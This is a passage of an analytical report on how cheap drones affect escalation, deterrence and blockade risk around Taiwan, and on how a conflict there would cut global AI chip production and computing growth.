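If the type of aircraft had no effect on which three teams proposed strikes, the chance that they were exactly the three that had lost a crew would be 1 in 35. A player on a drone team said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a survey, 158 US officers also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

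The drone teams worried that not responding to their loss would invite more attacks. One team planned to send fighter escorts with future drones, which would put pilots back in danger, and threatened force if Katunia fired again. The teams had no live opponent, and all the players were Americans with military backgrounds, so the games cannot show how Chinese or Taiwanese leaders would react.

Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, raises a more serious problem. The book argues that drones produce more conflicts but milder ones, yet it never works out whether the total amount of violence rises or falls. The sum would look like this:

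`risk of war = flights × chance of a shootdown × chance that a shootdown leads to war`

In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down a drone than an equally threatening crewed jet. If a state also flew three times as often because drones are cheap, there would be 15 times as many shootdowns. The risk of war would then fall only if shooting down a drone were less than a fifteenth as likely to start a war as shooting down a crewed jet, and nobody has measured how likely a drone shootdown is to start one.

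Drone encounters around Taiwan are already increasing. *Taiwan Report Highlights Evolving Security Orientation* (RANE, 2025) summarises a Taiwanese report that China has used drones to probe the island's early-warning systems. After drones flew over Kinmen in 2022, Taiwan's defence minister described China's use of drones against Taiwan as a "first strike". *Drones Over the Strait* (Brar, 2025) notes that both sides have so far handled such incidents with restraint. But they have little direct military communication, and one side could mistake a drone incursion or a shootdown for an act of war.

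Lin-Greenberg expects a state's restraint to weaken as it repeatedly loses drones, and to weaken sooner if it has few of them. This would apply to Taiwan, which has few large drones.

### Would either side have to shoot first?

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war looks possible. Cheap drones could undermine it because they must be kept near the fighting, where the enemy can destroy them. China's short-range ballistic missiles can reach Taiwan in eight minutes, according to the Belfer Center. A commander who expects to lose stored drones has a reason to launch them early, and China has a reason to destroy them first. Wuthnow's finding makes this worse, because if the PLA expects American forces to fight anyway, it has less to lose by attacking Okinawa at the start.

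The pressure to strike first depends on where the drones are. Suppose the United States stores 10,000 LUCAS drones on Okinawa and a Chinese missile costs $1 million. If the drones are in 20 warehouses, each missile could destroy 500 of them, worth $17.5 million. If they are spread among 500 scattered containers, each missile could destroy only 20, worth $700,000, and China would have to find every container. Hiding and scattering the drones therefore removes most of the reward for striking first.

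The effect also depends on the type of drone. Taiwan's FPV crews gain nothing by firing before the landing craft are within a few kilometres, and propeller-driven attack drones are too slow to work well in a surprise attack. The long-range drones that Pettyjohn and Campbell want for Taiwan's outer layer of defence are more of a problem, because they could also reach the Chinese ports where an invasion fleet would load. Brar reports that Beijing regards long-range Taiwanese attack drones as a destabilising provocation. Shorter-range drones would reassure China more, but Taiwan could launch them from fewer places.

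### Attacking before the build-up is finished

A defender that announces a big build-up also tells its opponent when attacking will become harder. Taiwan's drone production target is set for 2028, and the US Navy expects to have its new crewless vessels in the region by 2030. American officials often say that China wants to be able to invade by 2027. China's leaders could conclude from these dates that waiting would only reduce their chances.

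The invented numbers from the denial example show when this would happen. Invading now is worth 10 to China. Once Taiwan has its drones, the chance of success falls to 20 per cent and invading is worth −20. China's choice now depends on how much it values peace, including trade and the hope of unification without a war. If peace is worth 20, China waits whether or not Taiwan builds the drones. If peace is worth only 5, China has a reason to attack even if Taiwan builds nothing, so the build-up may affect when China attacks more than whether it does.

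The build-up is dangerous if it itself makes peace less valuable to China. The threat of invasion gives Beijing some of its leverage over Taiwan. If drones removed that threat, the value of peace to China might fall from 20 to 5, and China would attack when it would otherwise have left Taiwan alone. American and Taiwanese leaders can reduce this risk by leaving Beijing reasons to think that time is not against it, for example by not moving towards formal independence.

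Factories can build drones in months, more quickly than submarines or fighters, which gives China less time to exploit the gap before they are ready. Taiwan has given up much of this advantage. According to ChinaTalk, the legislature funded only American arms in May 2026, partly because of concern about corruption in domestic procurement. China will now be able to track the drone build-up through yearly votes on its funding.

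### The arms race

The Belfer Center argues that Replicator will feed a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. China could see a growing American stock of autonomous weapons as provocative and respond with more drones and anti-drone defences of its own. The race might favour Beijing, which has more factories, lower costs, a stronger commercial drone industry and, in the centre's view, less regard for international law. Rising tension could then set off the war Washington wants to prevent. The Diplomat (2025) also warned that the race might be creating the crisis both sides hope to avoid, noting that China's Jiu Tian, a jet-powered drone that carries smaller ones, was due to enter service within weeks of the first Replicator systems.

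China was working on drone swarms before Replicator, however. ISW's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) cites a study that traced the first swarm patent application linked to the PLA to 2009, 14 years before the Pentagon announced the programme. China would probably have built drones even if the United States had built none. American programmes may have affected how fast China builds its drones and what defences it builds against American ones. Easton found Chinese experts recommending ship-mounted lasers, better intelligence and jamming, and attacks on American supply lines.

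Those countermeasures should worry Taiwan more than the number of Chinese drones, because Taiwan would aim its drones at ships. If lasers let Chinese ships stop nine drones in ten instead of half, Taiwan could lose its denial advantage even if it kept up in production. The Belfer Center still recommends that the United States field the weapons quickly but carefully, and argues that this would strengthen deterrence without needless provocation.

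### Speed and error

American planners expect autonomous weapons to make thousands of coordinated decisions at machine speed, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard-run site. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the resulting fear of "flash wars" that would escalate before people could step in.

RAND tested the idea in a 2020 game set in a future where China dominates the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and everyone has autonomous forces. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, explains that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, published an account of the moves:

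| Move | Losses |
|---|---|
| Following its AI's instructions, China blockades one Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffles the Americans | none |
| China stops Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sinks a crewless cargo ship | a machine |
| China shoots down crewless submarine-hunting aircraft | machines |
| Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine | the first human deaths |
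| China fires missiles at the Japanese and American fleet | ships damaged, more deaths |

Japan and the United States then pulled their fleets back, and China declared victory. Wong said the game was different after the first deaths.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones. Escalation seemed least likely when people made the decisions and machines took the losses. Japan and the United States played closer to this way, though it let China set the pace. China's side resembled the most dangerous mix, in which machines made decisions while people were in the line of fire.

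RAND's result differs from Lin-Greenberg's, but both fit his expectation that restraint weakens as losses mount. RAND's players responded to the loss of machines by killing a crew, but they did so after several attacks, against a live opponent and under a blockade, whereas his teams faced one shootdown. In the Sasakawa account, the Japanese and American side deliberately took the step that killed people, so misunderstanding is at least as good an explanation as speed. RAND played one game, and it assumed much more capable machines than either side has now.

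Newer research has moved from AI weapons to AI that gives advice. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional US-China crisis, compared their choices with those of language models, and found that the models behaved differently. This is a reason not to let a model replace officials in a crisis, although the models tested are now several generations old.

Mistakes by autonomous drones would do the most damage in a blockade. The Belfer Center expects most civilian shipping to have left during an invasion, so a drone that attacked a ship near Taiwan would usually be attacking an enemy. In a blockade, the same water would be full of tankers, fishing boats and coastguard cutters. If 1,000 drones each attacked one ship and 1 per cent misidentified their targets, they would hit ten wrong ships, and hitting a single neutral tanker might be enough to widen the war.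 The centre thinks the US president would have to approve any use of such weapons, and would probably refuse in a blockade because nobody could programme them to avoid being either too aggressive or too passive.

### Invasion, blockade and harassment

Denial works against an invasion because thousands of soldiers have to land on a beach. It does little against a quarantine, in which China would announce stricter customs rules and its coastguard would start boarding merchant ships. Taiwan could hit a coastguard ship with a drone, but it would then have fired the first shot. The United States couldn't easily use autonomous weapons as a tripwire either. The Belfer Center points out that Washington would struggle to prove it had programmed its weapons to fire on ships that crossed a line, so China could test the line a little at a time.

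A blockade would also weaken the protection that drones give against an invasion. Chinese warships would already be at sea around the island, so the United States would have less warning if they began to cover a landing. China has rehearsed parts of a blockade. According to RANE, its forces have fired missiles at replicas of Taiwan's gas storage sites, and its navy and coastguard have practised inspections and captures.

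If drones make invasion look worse, China may turn to forms of pressure that drones make cheaper, such as a blockade. Whether that lowers the overall risk of war depends on how often blockades escalate. If drones cut the chance of an invasion by five percentage points but raised the chance of a blockade by ten, the risk of war would fall only if fewer than half of blockades led to war. Two of the five free-play runs in the CSIS blockade game led to war, but five runs are far too few to give a reliable rate. At 40 per cent, drones would reduce the risk of war by only one percentage point.

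## What would a conflict over Taiwan do to the supply of AI chips?

China could stop most of the world's production of AI chips without landing soldiers or attacking a chip plant. Taiwan generates most of its electricity from imported fuel, so a blockade lasting more than a few weeks would probably be enough. Harassment would mainly delay deliveries, while a bombardment or an invasion could eliminate years of output. Plants in the United States and Japan should reduce the loss from about 2028, but for now they can't replace the most important production steps.

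### Taiwan's share

TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) makes chips that other firms design. It had a record 72.5 per cent of that market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The figure covers old and new chips from TSMC's plants in every country, so it isn't Taiwan's share of advanced chips. The often-quoted figure of 92 per cent for that share comes from a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and refers to production capacity in 2019.

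In the third quarter of 2026, advanced chipmaking technologies brought in 79 per cent of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call. Chipmakers label each generation of technology in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, and TSMC counts 7 nm and below as advanced.

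| Generation | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue | Where TSMC makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 8% | Taiwan |
| 3 nm | 33% | Taiwan |
| 5 nm, including 4 nm | 28% | Taiwan and one plant in Arizona |
| 7 nm | 10% | Taiwan |

Even if the Arizona plant had made all of TSMC's 5 nm and 4 nm wafers, Taiwan would still account for 51 of the 79 points, or 65 per cent of TSMC's advanced sales. One plant can't have made nearly that many, so Taiwan's actual share is probably well above 90 per cent. Its share of the world total is somewhat lower, because Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips.

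AI processors depend on Taiwan even more than other advanced chips do. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the research group Epoch AI tracks sales of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All of these companies except Huawei rely on TSMC to make their main AI processors.

### What the plants abroad can make

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona, but only one plant there is in production. The table gives the position in December 2026.

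| Plant | What it makes now | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm chips, since late 2024 | |
| Arizona 2 | nothing yet | 3 nm from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona 3 | nothing yet | equipment arrives from September 2027 |
| Arizona 4 and 5 | nothing yet | no public production date |
| Japan 1 | older types of chip, such as image sensors | more of the same |
| Japan 2 | nothing yet | 3 nm in 2028 |
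| Germany | nothing yet | older types of chip for cars and industry |

The date for the third Arizona plant comes from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC broke ground on its fifth plant there on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a 4 nm process, which TSMC can run in Arizona. Their successor, Rubin, which Nvidia has recently started shipping, uses a 3 nm process. Until TSMC's second Arizona plant opens, the move to Rubin will therefore make AI computing more dependent on Taiwan.

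In 2025 TSMC said that about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nm and below would be in Arizona once the site was complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, but it gave no completion date. It is still building faster at home, with 13 advanced chip and packaging plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that each new generation starts in Taiwan because production has to stay close to research. In June he argued that Taiwan's network of suppliers remains unmatched, according to Chen's *TSMC chairman dismisses rival cluster pushes, says Taiwan's supply chain remains unmatched* (2026).

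### Steps with no substitute

After an AI processor's wafer leaves the plant, advanced packaging joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Limited capacity for this step has restricted how many AI chips the world can make. TSMC is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in the Taiwanese county of Chiayi, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026). In October Wei said he believed no other company was yet mass-producing packages as large as TSMC's biggest.

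The first chips TSMC made in Arizona reportedly went to Taiwan for packaging, the research firm TrendForce wrote in 2025. In January 2026, TrendForce reported that TSMC was still seeking permits for its first packaging plant in Arizona. If a conflict cut off Taiwan before another packaging plant could take over, even wafers made in Arizona might not become usable AI processors.

The newest chips and the research behind the next ones have no quick replacement either. Moving a chip design from TSMC to Samsung or Intel usually takes more than a year, because engineers have to adapt it to a different process and test it again. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the plants and reaching full production takes five to seven years. TSMC expects to start volume production of its next generation, A14, in 2028,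 and a war that scattered its researchers could delay later generations for all its customers.

Taiwan also depends on other countries to produce AI chips. South Korean and American companies make most of the memory that goes into AI processors, and TSMC's equipment comes largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The head of Taiwan's chip industry association said in September that no single country could dominate the supply chain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip industry sees revenue soaring 40 percent in 2026* (2026).

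### Harassment

Drone flights, ship inspections and military exercises would mainly disrupt transport and leave the plants running. According to *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026), Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods from January to August 2026, and 33.5 per cent of that was data-processing machines. Exports averaged about $2.4 billion a day. If drones closed the main ports and airports for a week, about $16.5 billion of goods would leave late, but customers would still get most of them.

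Repeated closures would do more harm than a single long one. Insurers can withdraw war-risk cover from ships and aircraft at a few days' notice, and few airlines will fly without it. Customers might also place their next orders with other chipmakers, though they have no other supplier for the newest chips yet.

Cheap, deniable drones raise this risk more than any other kind of weapon. Each incident does little damage, and recovery takes days unless the incident escalates.

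### Blockade

A blockade that left the skies open would stop Taiwan's chip production before it stopped exports, because chips are light enough to fly out. A bare wafer weighs about 130 g, so 100,000 wafers, a plausible month's output for one advanced process, weigh about 13 tonnes. Even if packing made the load ten times as heavy, a large military transport plane could carry it in four flights.

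The fuel needed to make the chips is far heavier than the chips themselves, and it arrives by sea. With the fuel stocks in the CSIS blockade game, Taiwan would have roughly 57 per cent of its normal electricity after ten days and about 17 per cent after week seven. TSMC uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. At 57 per cent, the government could keep TSMC's plants running if homes and other industries went short. At 17 per cent, TSMC would need more than half of the remaining power, and hospitals and water pumps would need power too. Advanced chip production would therefore probably stop between the second and seventh weeks.

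Materials could run out as well. When the war with Iran threatened supplies in spring 2026, TSMC reassured investors that it bought gases such as helium and hydrogen from several regions and held safety stocks. It added that the government had secured enough liquefied gas to last until at least May. Buying from several regions protects TSMC against a war in one of them, but much less against a blockade of Taiwan, because every supplier's ships would have to reach the same island.

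Chip output could take months to recover after the power came back, because an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the plant. Suppose a blockade lasts 20 weeks and production stops after seven weeks. If every half-finished wafer survives, the world loses 13 weeks of output. If they are all ruined, replacing them takes another 13 weeks, so the loss is 26 weeks, plus the time engineers need to check and restart the machines.

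Two published estimates put the cost of a blockade in the trillions of dollars. The Rhodium Group (2022), an American research firm, put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk in *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, before any sanctions or military response. Bloomberg Economics (2024), in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, estimated the first-year loss of output for a blockade and for a war:

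| Loss of GDP in the first year | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World | 5% | 10.2% |
| Taiwan | 12.2% | 40% |
| China | 8.9% | 16.7% |
| United States | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Taiwan's whole chip industry expects to earn about $300 billion in 2026, which is 3 per cent of the $10 trillion that Bloomberg estimates a war would cost. The rest of the loss would come from the cars, phones and servers that companies couldn't build without the chips, and from the collapse of trade and financial markets. Both estimates of the loss predate the expected rise of more than 40 per cent in Taiwan's chip revenue in 2026, so they may understate the part that comes from AI.

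Of the four scenarios, drones probably raise the danger to chip supply most in a long blockade, because they make the blockade cheaper to keep up and Taiwan's own drones do little to break it.

### Bombardment

A bombardment could stop chip production even if every plant escaped damage. Plants need steady power, clean water and working roads, and strikes on the power grid would affect every plant. They also need staff, but Taiwan would call up reservists, including some engineers, and the foreign technicians who maintain the machines would leave if they could. Ports and airports would close to ordinary traffic, and customers would wait until the fighting ended before sending designs or money.

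Recovery time would depend on what was damaged. Repairing a grid takes weeks or months, as Ukraine has shown by repeatedly restoring power under fire, but replacing a chip plant takes years. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and reached full production there at the end of 2024. It has since tried to cut construction to two years, and its second plant there will need about nine months to go from equipment arrival to full production. At that pace, a replacement would take almost three years under good conditions.

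Conditions after a war would be worse. Chipmaking equipment was already in short supply in October 2026, when TSMC had nearly 20 plants under construction around the world. Replacing several plants would mean ordering hundreds more machines from the same few manufacturers that were struggling to equip the new ones.

One-way attack drones would let China prolong a bombardment, hitting the same power lines again after engineers had repaired them and its missiles had run low. Cheap interceptor drones would help Taiwan most by protecting the grid.

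### Invasion

If China invaded and won, it would control Taiwan's chip plants as well as having damaged them. It couldn't keep them running for long without foreign parts, software and technicians, and foreign governments would almost certainly forbid their companies to supply them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in a 2022 television interview that an invasion would leave the company's plants inoperable because they depend on constant contact with the outside world. TSMC has an interest in saying this because it wants peace, but the claim also matches how the industry works.

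A failed invasion would not save the chip supply either. Taiwan survives in the base scenario of the CSIS wargame, but only after weeks of fighting. Customers would lose about the same amount of output in the first year whichever side won. The outcome would matter later, because only an independent Taiwan could expect suppliers, engineers and investors to come back.

Taiwan's drones protect chip production mainly by deterring a Chinese landing. If China lands anyway, the drones may save the island, but the fighting would take place on the western side, where TSMC's main plants are.

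### A year without most new AI chips

Epoch AI's figures can be used to estimate how a cut in chip supply would affect the world's AI computing power. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales had grown at that rate for a long time and no chips were retired, the installed total would also grow 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.6-fold over the past year.

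With steady growth of this kind, sales at today's rate add ln 2.5, or about 0.92, of the installed total in a year. Suppose a conflict stops sales from growing and also removes a share s of them for m months. Then

`growth of the total in one year = 0.92 × (1 − s × m / 12)`

The last column below compares the result with the normal trend. For example, a total that has grown by 9 per cent has reached the level it would normally reach in about one month, so it is 11 months behind.

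| What happens to the supply | Growth in the year | Months behind the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 150% | 0 |
| Stays flat, no cut | 92% | 3.5 |
| 90% cut for six months | 50% | 7 |
| 70% cut for a year | 27% | 9 |
| 90% cut for a year | 9% | 11 |
| Complete stop for a year | 0% | 12 |

The six-month row roughly matches the 20-week blockade in which the plants lost all their half-finished wafers. The 70 per cent row shows how much Arizona could help if it made 30 per cent of the world's AI chips and packaged them itself. Its output would triple the remaining growth, from 9 to 27 per cent, but the total would still be nine months behind.

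The Decoder reported that in January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia processor from 2022. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 35 million by December. Another year at that rate would add roughly 52 million. After a 90 per cent cut, that year would add about 3 million, roughly what the chip company Broadcom ships in five months at its pace for the third quarter of 2026.

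The calculation leaves out several things that matter:

- Chips already made but not yet installed would cushion the first months.
- Plants outside Taiwan would go on expanding, so supply from them would not stay flat.
- Old chips wear out. If a tenth of them failed in a year, a 90 per cent cut would leave the total no larger than before.
- Epoch AI's measure of capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, faster than raw computing power, so the setback could be larger on that measure.
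- Growth may already be slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but not enough to rule out chance or a lull before the Rubin chips arrive.

Existing data centres outside Taiwan would keep working, so people wouldn't lose the AI they already use. Companies would compete for a nearly fixed supply of computing, its price would rise, and those that owned the most chips at the start would keep their advantage. Better software would still let companies do more with the same chips.

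### Does the silicon shield deter war?

The journalist Craig Addison argued in *Silicon Shield* (2001) that Taiwan's chips protect it. In this view, China won't attack because its own economy needs the chips, and the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

China's need for Taiwan's chips is a weaker deterrent to war than it once was. American export controls bar China from buying the most advanced AI chips, so it has less to lose if Taiwan stops making them. The Hoover Institution judges that China can already make chips close enough to the leading edge for military drones. Bloomberg estimates that a war would still cost China almost 17 per cent of its GDP, but much of that would come from lost trade and sanctions, which would hurt it even if Taiwan made no chips.

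American dependence has moved in the opposite direction, since American companies buy most of the world's AI processors. Taiwan would still have most of the capacity even if Arizona reached its 30 per cent, so critics of TSMC's move there are worrying too early when they say that every Arizona plant gives Washington one less reason to fight. Still, chips probably give the United States a stronger reason to fight before 2028 than after, when the plants in Arizona and Japan should be making 3 nm chips.

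History doesn't support the idea that Taiwan's chips prevent war, or the idea that they cause it. China's Communist government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, and TSMC was founded in 1987, so chips can't be the basis of the claim. China also went decades without invading before Taiwan had chips to deter it. Since 2022, Chinese military pressure on Taiwan has grown along with world demand for its chips, so any deterrent effect the chips have does not extend to harassment.

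Some strategists think the shield could even attract an attack. To reduce that danger, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, leaving Beijing nothing to seize. But captured plants would soon stop working anyway, so seizing them is already a poor reason for a war. The threat might also frighten Taiwan's people and customers more than it frightened China's leaders, who want the island for other reasons.

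Denying the chips to the United States is a better motive, and the race to build more capable AI strengthens it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States and its partners have 30 million H100 equivalents and China has 4 million, and that both buy chips at the rate in the formula above. If a conflict cut new supply to the United States and its partners by 90 per cent but spared China's, they would have 32.8 million after a year and China would have 7.7 million. The American lead would shrink from 7.5 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1, and after a second such year to about 3 to 1.

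China would gain ground on the United States in AI but would not catch up, and it would suffer a deep recession and perhaps a war with the United States. Accepting those consequences makes sense only to leaders who believe that a year or two of AI progress will decide which country dominates. That belief is dangerous whether or not it is true, because it gives Beijing a reason to blockade Taiwan and Washington a reason to fight for the island. Building packaging plants outside Taiwan would weaken the motive on both sides, since a blockade would then do less harm to the United States.

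### Do drones need advanced chips?

Most drones don't need AI chips. An FPV drone or a Shahed uses ordinary chips, which many countries make, for its motors, radio and navigation. The Hoover Institution thinks that for now, factories and parts matter more to drone production than a lead in chips, and that a Western lead would probably start to matter only around 2030, if China hasn't closed the gap by then. A battery shortage has already hurt Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had to ration the batteries it supplied with its drones after China imposed sanctions on it in October 2024.

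A drone that recognises ships without a link to a human operator needs a capable processor on board, and swarms need more computing still. The Hoover Institution expects cheaper computing to give American weapons a growing advantage over five to 15 years if China can't keep up. But a powerful processor draws power and gives off heat, which shortens a drone's range, and this matters most for the drones that must fly furthest from home.

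Training target-recognition software also takes the kind of data-centre chips that a war would cut off. Once trained, though, the software can be copied to any number of drones at almost no cost. Both sides would enter a war with this software already built, so a chip shortage would slow improvements to it more than it would slow drone production.

Ordinary chips are a bigger concern for Taiwan's partners. Taiwan makes many of them, and it now also exports drones and parts to European customers who want to avoid Chinese suppliers. A blockade would cut off these supplies along with the AI processors, while China's drone factories, which need far less from Taiwan, would keep working.
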